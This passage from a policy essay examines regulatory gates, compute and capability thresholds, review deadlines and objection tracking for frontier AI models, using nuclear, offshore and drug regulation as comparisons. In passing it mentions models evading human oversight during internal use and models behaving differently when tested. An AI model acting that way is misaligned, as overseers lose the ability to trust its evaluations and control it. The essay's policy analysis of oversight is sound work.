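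A simpler rule would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index in a METR chart. Closing that gap would let outsiders see what the companies were using. However, a model that is unsafe for the public because it helps with biological weapons can still be reasonably safe for 50 vetted engineers to use. The rule would also give developers a reason to release models early, so that their own researchers could use them.

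### Before outsiders get the model

Limited release gives a model to selected users, such as companies that defend critical infrastructure. The developer's safety case can now include logs from internal use and the results of outside testers' attempts to break the safeguards. The developer needs to show only that these users, under these restrictions, are unlikely to cause serious harm or give anyone else access. Delay can also be dangerous at this stage. If attackers will have a similar model in three months, a two-month review leaves defenders only one month to use theirs first.

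General release requires a broader claim because the users will include people who spend weeks trying to defeat the safeguards. In the biology example, the developer would need a convincing novice trial at this stage, or strong evidence that its refusals and monitoring work. Limited release should have provided some of that evidence, but selected users behave better than the public, so they are a poor guide to how often safeguards will fail.

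A developer has the most to lose financially here. If a new model would bring in $12 billion a year, a month's delay costs $1 billion in revenue, and users go without the model's benefits for that month. Parekh reports that Anthropic has nonetheless paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw access after a mistake, but it can't undo harm that users have already done.

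Publishing the weights is different because nobody can take them back. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model without monitoring, or train it further to remove its refusals. A safety case that depends on the developer's controls therefore fails as soon as the weights are public.

The remaining safety case is mostly a demanding inability case. The developer must show that the model would not give dangerous help even after a skilled team had removed its safeguards and connected it to better tools, including tools that don't exist yet. Months of experience with a version that customers reach through the developer's own service would help by showing what people try to do with the model. Waiting is also less burdensome than it looks because most customers can use that version in the meantime. The delay would mainly affect researchers and small companies that need the weights themselves.

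If a regulator could have only one gate after internal deployment, there is a good case for putting it before the release of a model's weights. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act bill instead lists releasing weights, like adding a new feature, as an example of a "substantial modification". The developer would have to publish a new report before or when it releases the weights, but could then go ahead.

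### After a substantial modification

A modification can make an accepted safety case out of date. Suppose reviewers accepted a chat model because it could only answer questions, and the developer then lets it run code and remember earlier conversations. This changes the risk, even though the weights may be identical. The developer would have plenty of evidence from the old version, so it could argue only that the changes do not raise the risk above the level reviewers accepted. If the review covers only what changed, delay should do fairly little harm unless the modification fixes a fault, so urgent fixes need an exception.

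British nuclear operators face the same problem whenever they alter a plant. Their licences require them to sort modifications by safety significance, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require its approval for the most serious ones. A similar rule for AI would need to account for small changes that add up. If each update raises the success rate of an attack by 2%, none looks substantial, but after 30 updates the rate is about 81% higher. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one they accepted, not the last one the developer released.

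The FRONTIER bill's definition has two gaps. First, a change counts only if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer's own framework would set out how the company decides that, though under criteria the Under Secretary must write. Second, the definition covers only changes in how a developer deploys a model, and the bill uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to others. Giving an internal model control of the company's training software would apparently not qualify.

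### What the rules and proposals require

The rules in force and the main proposals differ more in timing than in approach.

| Stage | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | No report specific to the model | Large developers register their identity and ownership | Notice within two weeks once the developer knows a model will reach 10²⁵ operations; lighter tests at points the developer sets | Risk assessment when training starts |
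| Internal use | Large developers send risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | The same, but the government must agree to any other schedule; ongoing IVO assessment of the very largest | Little beyond the developer's own tests until a model is on the market | Risk assessment, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before the model helps build successors |
| Release | Public report by the time of release | Public report by the time of release | Report to the AI Office by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases | Mandatory outside testing |
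| Prior approval | No | No | No | Not automatic, but the government could block each step |

California's law was an advance because it covers internal use at all. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage the risk that a model used internally will evade human oversight. But a company could finish a model in early January, use it to help train a successor in February, and send its summary at the end of March without missing a deadline. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* accepts that California will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research.

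The FRONTIER bill's ongoing assessment is stronger, because an IVO could examine an internal model before anyone outside the company had used it. But the developer would not have to wait for the IVO's opinion. The bill also forbids a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration, but registration requires only names, addresses, owners, contact details and a fee. Congress could make registration a real review gate by requiring a safety case as well.

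Under the EU Code of Practice, the AI Office may first see the developer's full argument on the day the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. After that, it must update the report when the justification no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. The Code also asks for internal gates, which are useful, but the developer itself decides whether risks are acceptable enough to continue with development or use.

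The idea of prior approval predates all of these rules. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them. They warned that dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly, which is a reason to begin oversight before release. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before they began training it. The laws that followed mostly required reports. Three years after that paper, proposals again centre on prior approval, with much more focus on what happens inside the company.

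### Which models should face the gates

A regulator can't review every model, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones. The FRONTIER bill and California's law both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, as did a reporting rule that President Biden introduced in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (fragment of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁶. If 30,000 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would last about 96 days.

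Computing power is an attractive trigger because developers must plan how much they will use. A regulator can therefore know before a training run starts that a model will cross the threshold, so this is one of the few triggers that could work for a gate before training. Very large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. However, the threshold relies on the assumption that the most dangerous models need the most computing power.

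That assumption looked much weaker after 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published data on the training of Anthropic's models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports him as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter on that post quotes Anthropic as saying that the models below 10²⁶ included some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", but points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

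Under the FRONTIER bill, a model trained with less computing than the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. If Anthropic has trained one model above the threshold, it would count as a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish the bill's release report for a more capable model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, which closes one loophole, but it does not mention the computing that a developer uses to generate training data with another model. Because the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, Congress would have to fix the problem itself.

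The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the model in that example, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. But a lower threshold would only work temporarily. If developers become three times as efficient every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in one year would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Cutting the threshold to keep up would also bring in many weak models from less efficient developers. A better rule would cover every new model from a company that spends heavily on AI, and use capability to decide which ones need a full review.

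One possible measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Researchers often express it as perplexity, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone.

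Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better training methods. Kaplan adds that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it could trigger an early gate. But loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning. If it were the only trigger, regulators could not distinguish between two models with the same loss, even if one were far better at hacking because its developer had then trained it on hacking tasks for two months.

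Capability tests measure the danger more directly. They come too late for a gate before training but could be used at all the others. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance and link test results to decisions about development and deployment. Amodei's last principle would put something similar into law by blocking models that reach capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

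Lifland prefers caps on research computing to these thresholds, and thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of the companies' own work.

A capability trigger gives a lot of power to whoever runs the test. Suppose a model needs review if it solves at least half the tasks in a hacking test. The developer gives it one attempt at each task and records 44%. An outside team gives it ten attempts and better tools, and records 61%. Both teams report their results truthfully, but only the second result triggers a review. The developer also has a financial reason to stop testing once it has the lower number. Both results could also be misleading if the model behaves differently when tested.

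The tests are also becoming too easy. Developers often justify a release by showing that a model's abilities are below some limit, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few tests are still hard enough to show this. When a model solves every task, the test gives only a minimum for its ability. The post suggests using unsolved problems. Solving one would show that a model is very capable, but failing to solve a famous mathematical problem is little evidence about whether it could help a novice with a virus.

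For internal deployment, a regulator could instead measure what the company does with its models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A sharp rise in the amount of research done by AI would be a sensible reason for an extra review. However, the company holds all the underlying data, and people could easily disagree about which work counts as AI's own.

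Outside evaluators with access to the company can check such figures, but the public may be unable to verify their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate concern. A regulator relying on the published version would struggle to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it needs the unredacted evidence and at least a few people who can rerun the tests.

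The annawang proposal has a sensible way to reduce arguments about exact scores. It would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level would exclude harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claimed to be below the line would face a penalty. A regulator could go further and presume that every new model from a leading developer needs review unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer would then have a reason to test thoroughly, because a weak test would no longer exempt the model from review.

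## Review deadlines and the pace of model releases

Requiring every new model from a leading developer to face review would catch more dangerous models, but it would also give reviewers far more cases, and each developer would want a quick answer. Many regulators in this position work to a statutory clock, a legal limit on how long they may take to decide. A 30-day limit can still mean two weeks or six months in practice, depending on four rules:

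- Start: the clock may start when the developer submits its safety case, or only when the regulator agrees that the case is complete. If it depends on completeness, an official who is behind schedule can gain time by calling a submission incomplete.
- Pauses: the clock may stop while the developer answers a question. That seems fair, since the regulator can't control how fast the developer replies, but an official could also stop the clock with a trivial question.
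- Extensions: reviewers may be able to give themselves more time, or they may need permission from someone senior.
- Default outcome: if time runs out, the law may treat the regulator's silence as approval or as refusal. It may also attach no consequence, so that everyone keeps waiting.

### An Australian assessment that took 85 days

NOPSEMA has 90 days to accept or reject a safety case, or 30 days for a revision, but it can instead notify the operator that it is unable to decide and propose a new timetable.

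NOPSEMA's public record of assessment 3761 gives every date in one such review. The operator submitted the safety case on 9 November 2016, and the 30-day limit required a response by 9 December. On 7 December NOPSEMA told the operator that it could not yet decide, apparently because the assessment was complex, and moved the date to 16 January. On 13 December it asked for more written information and sent a second notice. The operator replied on 25 January, a day before its answer was due, and NOPSEMA accepted the safety case on 2 February 2017.

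The assessment took 85 days, almost three times the nominal limit, but the operator spent 43 of those days preparing its answer, so NOPSEMA had the case for only 42. An agency that doesn't count time spent waiting for answers could correctly report 42 days for an assessment that the operator correctly says took 85. An AI regulator should publish the individual dates, as NOPSEMA did here, because readers couldn't see this difference from a statement that it met its deadlines.

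The delay did not allow the operator to start work that needed the new case, but an operator can usually continue under its earlier case during a revision. A developer would be in much the same position if it kept selling its previous model while reviewers studied the next one.

### Drug and reactor deadlines in the United States

The FDA negotiates goals for its review times with the drug industry, which pays fees in return. It aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within 10 months, and on 90% of priority applications within six. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that time is counted from the end of a 60-day period in which the FDA decides whether the application is complete enough to review, so the goals are about 12 and eight months from submission. If the company makes a major addition to its application, the FDA can extend the goal by three months. If the FDA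 misses the goal, the company still can't sell the drug until it is approved.

The FDA uses the opposite default for the first human trials of a drug. The company may begin 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency imposes a hold.

The May 2025 executive order that cut back the NRC's advisory committee also told the agency to set an 18-month limit for final decisions on building and operating new reactors. Combined licences have taken an average of 85 months since 2000, almost five times as long. The NRC can pause the 18-month period only when the applicant is at fault. The order enforces the limit by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover from applicants, rather than by granting automatic approval.

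| Review | Limit | Start | Extra time | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian offshore safety case | 90 days, or 30 for a revision | Submission | NOPSEMA gives notice and proposes new dates | No acceptance |
| New US drug | 10 months, or six for priority drugs | 60 days after submission if the active ingredient is new | Three months after a major addition | No approval |
| First human trial of a US drug | 30 days | FDA receives the application | FDA can impose a hold | Trial may begin |
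| New US reactor | 18 months | First required step | Only for the applicant's failures | No licence, but capped fees |
| Frontier model under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | Unspecified | Unspecified | No legal bar to release |

### The June 2026 executive order

The last row of the table comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

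The 30 days count back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be earlier than its public launch. The developer chooses that date. Since the order sets a maximum but no minimum, a developer that offered access for three days would apparently comply. The order also has no rule for pausing or extending the period.

It is just as unclear which models qualify. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. A chat model that is poor at hacking might never qualify, even if it might help a novice make a biological weapon.

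A developer can legally release its model without waiting for the 30-day period to end, because the order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. But the government has other powers, and later in June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. A developer that knew this would probably hesitate to treat the end of the period as permission to release.

The review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gives some idea of how fast the government can work. OpenAI had limited the model to approved organisations by 26 June, when Fortune (2026) reported the restriction, and released it publicly on 9 July. In those two weeks, CAISI ran additional tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Keeping experts available is a good way to avoid delays like the 43 days NOPSEMA spent waiting for an answer. However,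 a White House official denied that the government had given any "green light" and said that companies make release decisions. Nobody has published a safety case or reasons that would help outsiders judge whether two weeks was enough.

### What happened after August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and officials finished it by the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it.

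Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting. According to their accounts in a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It would limit employees' access during the 30 days and require detailed logs of who used a model. Various officials would conduct the review, with no single office responsible, so it is unclear who could grant an extension.

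CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted it made public. Secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the document, because a smaller developer can't plan a launch without knowing the rules for review deadlines.

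US agencies seem to have been reviewing models by September, since the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had finished with them. But the government does not appear to have published the dates of any review since August. On 30 September six companies signed a separate commitment with the White House that includes independent audits. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

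It is hard to learn much from release dates alone, as OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, shows. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. It slowed the release to add safety testing and launched the model 27 days later, on 3 September. That is close to the order's 30 days, but OpenAI chose the delay itself, and it is unclear whether a government also reviewed the model during that time.

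In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but objects that the government has not defined when the review period starts or what justifies extending it. She wants a fixed limit on review time, followed by release unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. These figures would reveal very little about how to misuse a model, so the case for keeping them secret is weak.

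### How many cases would be open at once

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The number of cases open at any time is, on average, the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one takes. Four models in 49 days is about 0.082 a day, so at that rate:

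- a 90-day review would leave 0.082 × 90, or about seven, of Google's cases open at once;
- a 30-day review would leave 0.082 × 30, or about two.

With seven cases open, reviewers could still be writing up the first model when Google submitted the eighth.

Seven weeks is a short period, and Google may not keep up this pace. The result also depends on whether one counts releases or the gaps between them. Four releases have only three gaps, which over seven weeks would mean five or six cases open at once with a 90-day review. Some of the releases may also be similar enough that they don't need separate cases.

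Even a slower developer can replace a model before a 90-day review of it ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and replaced it at the top of its range with GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. A 90-day review of GPT-5.6 that started on its launch day would have finished on 7 October, more than a month after Astra came out.

### Why a nearly full schedule causes long delays

At four models in seven weeks, one developer would submit about 30 cases a year, so two such developers would submit 60. If reviewers can complete 65 cases a year, it might seem that they have enough capacity. The simplest formula for a queue suggests otherwise:

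mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a regulator can review 65 safety cases a year and receives 60, the mean time from submission to decision is 73 days. Raising capacity by 23%, to 80 cases a year, cuts the mean time to a quarter of that, or 18 days.

The delay comes from cases arriving close together. If two arrive on the same day, one has to wait. A team with plenty of spare time soon catches up, but a team that is busy 92% of the time may still be behind when the next case arrives. In the example, reviewers with capacity for 65 cases spend less than six days working on each, so the other 67 or so days are waiting time.

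The formula assumes that a single team reviews cases one at a time, in the order they arrive. It assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes the system has run long enough to reach a steady state.

A single team could not review a frontier model in six days. A more realistic agency might have ten teams, each completing 6.5 cases a year, or one about every eight weeks, for the same total capacity of 65. With the other assumptions unchanged, a case would wait about 54 days for a team and then take 56 days to review. If the agency added two teams, the average wait would fall to about six days. Spare capacity therefore still greatly reduces the wait, although it can't shorten the eight-week review.

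The assumption that safety cases arrive at random is probably too optimistic. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the week that OpenAI launched Astra. Rivals tend to respond to each other's launches, and they might all try to submit before a holiday or a change in the law. Reviewers would then face a larger backlog than the formula predicts.

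Many cases can also miss the deadline even when the mean time is well below it. In the single-team example with capacity for 80 cases a year, the mean is 18 days, but about 19% of cases would take longer than 30. To finish 90% within 30 days, the agency would need capacity for about 88 cases a year. An agency that tried to keep its staff fully occupied would therefore miss its deadlines regularly, and lawmakers who want a short deadline would need to accept some idle time.

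CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. If it did most of them after its first agreements with developers in August 2024, it averaged about two a month, well short of 60 a year. Many of them probably took much less work than reviewing a full safety case would.

### What deadlines do to decisions

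Deadlines might make reviewers more efficient or more careless. Much of the best-known evidence comes from the FDA, which got its review goals in a 1992 law. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

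For example, if 2% of other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the finding. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the errors but stood by their broad conclusion. The original odds ratios are therefore a poor basis for precise claims. In 2012, Carpenter and different co-authors published a longer study that again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

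Comparing approval dates also can't completely separate the effect of the deadline from the difficulty of the drug, because hard cases take longer. If reviewers approve simple drugs early and argue over the risky ones until the deadline, the late approvals will have more problems even if nobody rushed.

Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li partly avoided this problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) by looking at dates unrelated to how hard a drug is to review. They found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, in several countries. Drugs approved at those times had more reports of serious harm, including deaths. This suggests that reviewers try to finish pending applications before these dates, even without a legal deadline, and that some lower their standards to do it.

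Patent examination also provides good evidence. American patent examiners get less time for each application when they are promoted, so Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) could compare the same examiners before and after promotion. With less time, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents. An examiner must find and write down a reason to refuse an application, so granting it is easier.

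The same could happen in AI. If a reviewer had to write a detailed objection to stop a model, a shortage of time would favour release. NOPSEMA's assessors are in the opposite position, because they should reject a case when the operator hasn't supplied enough evidence. A regulator that wants time pressure to lead to caution should therefore require a longer explanation for accepting a safety case than for rejecting one.

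Deadlines can also have large benefits. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster drug reviews under the 1992 law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs approved under the law that later left the market at no more than about 56,000 years of life. But a drug's harms and benefits are roughly proportional to the number of people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it when reports of harm come in. A single mistake about a frontier model could do far more damage before anyone reacted, so the benefits of faster review may not outweigh the harms for AI.

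### Ways to reduce the queue

A developer could submit one safety case for a family of models. Suppose 60 models a year belong to 15 families of four, and that the first model in each family needs a full review while each of the others needs a quarter as much work. The total work would be 15 + 45 × 0.25, or the equivalent of about 26 full reviews instead of 60. An agency that could do 65 full reviews a year would use less than half of its capacity.

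This works only if the case covers the most dangerous member of the family. Otherwise, a developer might get a small model accepted first and then argue that the same case covers a larger one. The case should set maximum capabilities and tool access, and minimum safeguards, for every member. A model outside those limits would need a new case. Smaller models also deserve some attention, since a developer may monitor them less closely to keep costs down.

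Reviewing only the changes since the last accepted version saves time for similar reasons, and NOPSEMA's 30-day limit for revisions reflects this. But reviewers need to be able to reopen an old conclusion, such as one that rests on a novice trial with a much weaker model.

Early submission would let reviewers do some of the work before the review period begins. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to share models that were as close to release as possible, according to Axios. This makes sense for testing, because an early version may be less capable than the finished one, but there is less reason to wait for documents. Reviewers could read the developer's threat analysis, security evidence and test plans months before the model is ready, and use the final weeks to check the results.

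Some evidence takes too long to produce within a short review period. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues gave participants eight weeks, almost twice the order's 30 days, and recruitment and analysis took more time. If reviewers first learn of a poor trial design on day one, they can't get a better trial by day 30. They would have to refuse the case, extend the deadline or accept weak evidence. The FDA lets makers of some drugs for serious conditions submit completed sections early, but the review clock starts only when the application is complete. An AI regulator could do the same, provided it treated early comments as provisional.

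As the formula shows, more staff would help most when the queue is nearly full. The 1992 drug law combined deadlines with fees that paid for more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Because the law introduced both at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but deadlines without the fees would probably have led to more rushed decisions or more missed goals. Experienced reviewers may also get less done for the first year or so while they train new ones.

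These remedies work best together. Hiring alone is expensive if developers keep releasing more models, and a small agency that relies only on family cases could be unable to handle several major launches in the same month.

### Approval or refusal when time runs out

De Mooy's proposal would treat silence as approval, so an overloaded agency couldn't hold up a model forever. The proposal would also require officials who want to continue a restriction to say what legal power they are using, which the secret framework apparently does not require.

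Deemed approval would let developers release some models before their review was finished, most often when reviewers were busiest. In the single-team example with a capacity of 65, about 29% of cases would take more than 90 days, and deemed approval at 90 days would clear all of those models for release. A developer could also make an unfinished review more likely by submitting a very large case just before a holiday.

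If the law treats silence as refusal, the same 29% of models would stay on hold, though many might be safe. Reviewers would have little reason to hurry, and a government that disliked a company could block it by doing nothing. Developers might respond by using their models internally for longer. If the rules left internal use unreviewed, that would be worse than a limited release.

As a rough calculation, suppose again that a month's delay costs $1 billion in revenue, and that the extra month gives reviewers a 50% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $100 billion of damage. The delay is then worth its cost if the chance that such a flaw exists is more than 2%. For a minor update, the chance is probably well below that. For a model much better at hacking than any predecessor, a chance above 2% seems plausible.

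The default should therefore depend on the model and on how easily the developer could reverse the decision. The FDA's 30-day rule for first trials is tolerable because a trial usually begins with a few people under medical supervision, and the agency can stop it later. A small update to an accepted model, running on the developer's own computers, could reasonably go ahead if reviewers raised no objection in time. Releasing a model's weights should wait for a decision, because nobody can recall them. The first model to cross a dangerous capability threshold should also wait, although the regulator could let vetted defenders use it in the meantime.

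Where the default is refusal, the rules need another way to discourage delay. The agency could refund part of its fee, much as the NRC loses fees under its cap, and publish the number of late cases. Reviewers could get one extension of perhaps 30 days, if a senior official outside the team approves it. This limit would prevent repeated notices, such as the two that the operator in NOPSEMA's assessment 3761 received within a week. The written notice should identify the unresolved objection and the evidence that would resolve it, so that the developer can use the extra time to produce that evidence.

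## How objections are recorded, answered and escalated

An objection is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case may be false or unsupported. If a reviewer raises one only in conversation, the developer can give a vague answer, and a year later nobody can tell whether anyone resolved it. Experienced regulators therefore write each objection down, grade it and track it until someone with authority closes it.

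If a reviewer objects that the novice trial in the biology case is too small, a useful record would name the challenged claim (that the model does not meaningfully help novices) and explain the problem (only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a large effect). It would also state what would resolve the objection, such as a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate. Reviewers can easily forget this last part, but without it the developer can't tell when it has done enough, and the reviewers can keep asking for more.

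After that, the objection can end in several ways:

- The developer supplies evidence that answers it.
- The developer changes the model, the safeguards or the claim so that the objection no longer applies, for example by offering the model only to vetted biologists.
- The regulator accepts the case on condition that the developer resolves the objection later.
- The objection stays open, and someone has to decide about the model anyway.

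### Queries, observations and issues

ONR grades its concerns when it assesses a new reactor design. A regulatory query is a request for clarification or more information, and does not necessarily mean anything is wrong. A regulatory observation identifies a possible shortfall that the designer must do new work to fix. A regulatory issue is a serious shortfall that could stop ONR from accepting the design.

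Regulators rarely grade an objection as serious. While assessing the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, ONR asked 2,003 questions, but the regulators published only two regulatory issues, one of them about civil engineering. Hitachi-GE's boiling water reactor also had two. ONR closed the last one, about the company's analysis of how likely accidents were, in April 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue* (2017).

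Grading lets senior officials find the two concerns that could stop a project among the 2,003 that mostly could not. But people may be tempted to grade a concern low to avoid an argument. The regulator should therefore assign the grade, based on what would follow if the objection were right. A reviewer should be able to raise the grade if the answer to a simple question is worrying.

### The AP1000's 51 issues

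Westinghouse began the assessment in 2007. In December 2011 ONR gave the AP1000 an interim acceptance and listed 51 unresolved issues that it considered significant but resolvable. These "GDA issues", named after the generic design assessment, are separate from the two regulatory issues. Nobody could start building the safety-related parts of an AP1000 in Britain until Westinghouse had resolved all 51.

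Westinghouse missed the deadline for its consolidated safety report, submitting it on 30 March 2011, too late for ONR to assess at that stage. ONR listed the gap as an issue instead of accepting the report unassessed.

Westinghouse then paused the process until its majority owner, Toshiba, had bought a stake in NuGeneration, which planned to build the reactors in Cumbria, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse AP1000 completes GDA process in the UK*. Work resumed in 2014, and ONR closed the last issue on 21 March 2017. That was more than five years after the interim acceptance, but the active work took less than three years.

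According to ONR's *New Nuclear Reactors* (2017), Westinghouse submitted about 600 documents, answered about 500 questions and held around 1,020 meetings with ONR during this final phase. ONR's staff spent almost 6,000 days on it, for which Westinghouse paid about £11.5 million. That averages roughly 118 staff days and £225,000 per issue. By comparison, the entire outside review of DeepMind's scheming safety case took about 78 days of work.

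Most of the effort improved the safety case rather than the reactor. ONR says Westinghouse put forward no new significant design enhancements in this phase. But ONR accepted 72 changes in the two categories with the most potential to affect safety. These changes came mainly from Westinghouse's normal development of the reactor for customers worldwide. Westinghouse also proposed improvements after the Fukushima accident, such as better flood protection for important batteries.

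One of the 51 issues concerned a large tank of water that the AP1000 relies on in some accidents to carry heat away from the core. Water that boils off is meant to condense and drain back into the tank. ONR thought Westinghouse had not justified its assumption about how much would be lost before it drained back, a problem that affected AP1000s everywhere. In response, Westinghouse ran physical tests, changed the plant, revised its analysis and altered its claims about keeping the reactor safely shut down.

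In another case, ONR found signs that the design of the reactor's major vessels might not comply with the relevant engineering code. It warned other regulators because companies abroad were already building AP1000s. A precise written objection is much easier to pass on than a general feeling that a safety case is weak.

### Closing an objection and carrying some of it forward

At ONR, the inspector who assessed a topic presents the argument for closing an issue to a panel of managers. The panel asks whether the designer has answered every query and whether the evidence is adequate, and it can challenge the inspector's reasoning. Even if the panel agrees, the issue stays formally open until ONR approves the final assessment report. The Chief Nuclear Inspector confirmed the overall decision on the AP1000.

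The panel is a useful check because an inspector who has spent years in meetings with a company may be tired of the argument or have come to share the company's view. The managers have a different weakness, since they are responsible for finishing the project. ONR's independent assurance staff also oversaw the panel's decision to accept the design, and an AI regulator should copy this.

The developer should answer objections and can propose closing them, but it should never be able to close them itself. Otherwise it would be judging its own answers, with a product launch depending on the result. BAE Systems showed the danger when it presented its unfinished hazard work on the Nimrod aircraft as complete.

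ONR can close an issue without resolving everything. It closed one on control systems but left the future operator to show that staff could safely remain in the remote shutdown room. Over the AP1000 assessment it recorded 708 such "assessment findings", 112 of them in the final phase. Most depended on the site, the choice of equipment or the progress of construction. It also noted 27 minor shortfalls that required no specific action. Toshiba abandoned the Cumbrian project in 2018, so no operator there had to address the findings.

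ONR could reasonably leave 708 matters for later only because it would have had further chances to stop the project before the reactor ran. Once an AI developer releases a model, the regulator may have no further chance to refuse permission. A regulator should therefore defer an objection only to a point where it can still refuse, such as the move from internal use to general release.

ONR also learned to agree deadlines with the operator instead of setting its own. For an earlier reactor, the EPR, it set 17 points by which the operator had to close ONR's findings, but the operator's construction schedule had only four. An AI regulator could similarly tie each condition to a milestone the developer already plans, as long as the developer can't avoid the condition by moving the milestone.

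A closed objection may need to be reopened. When NOPSEMA assesses a revised safety case, it can reject the revision and then ask the operator to revise the case already in force. The same power would be valuable to AI regulators, because a reviewer who finds a flaw in a new model's safeguards may realise that the previous model, which millions of people are using, has the same flaw.

### A disputed finding under the FRONTIER bill

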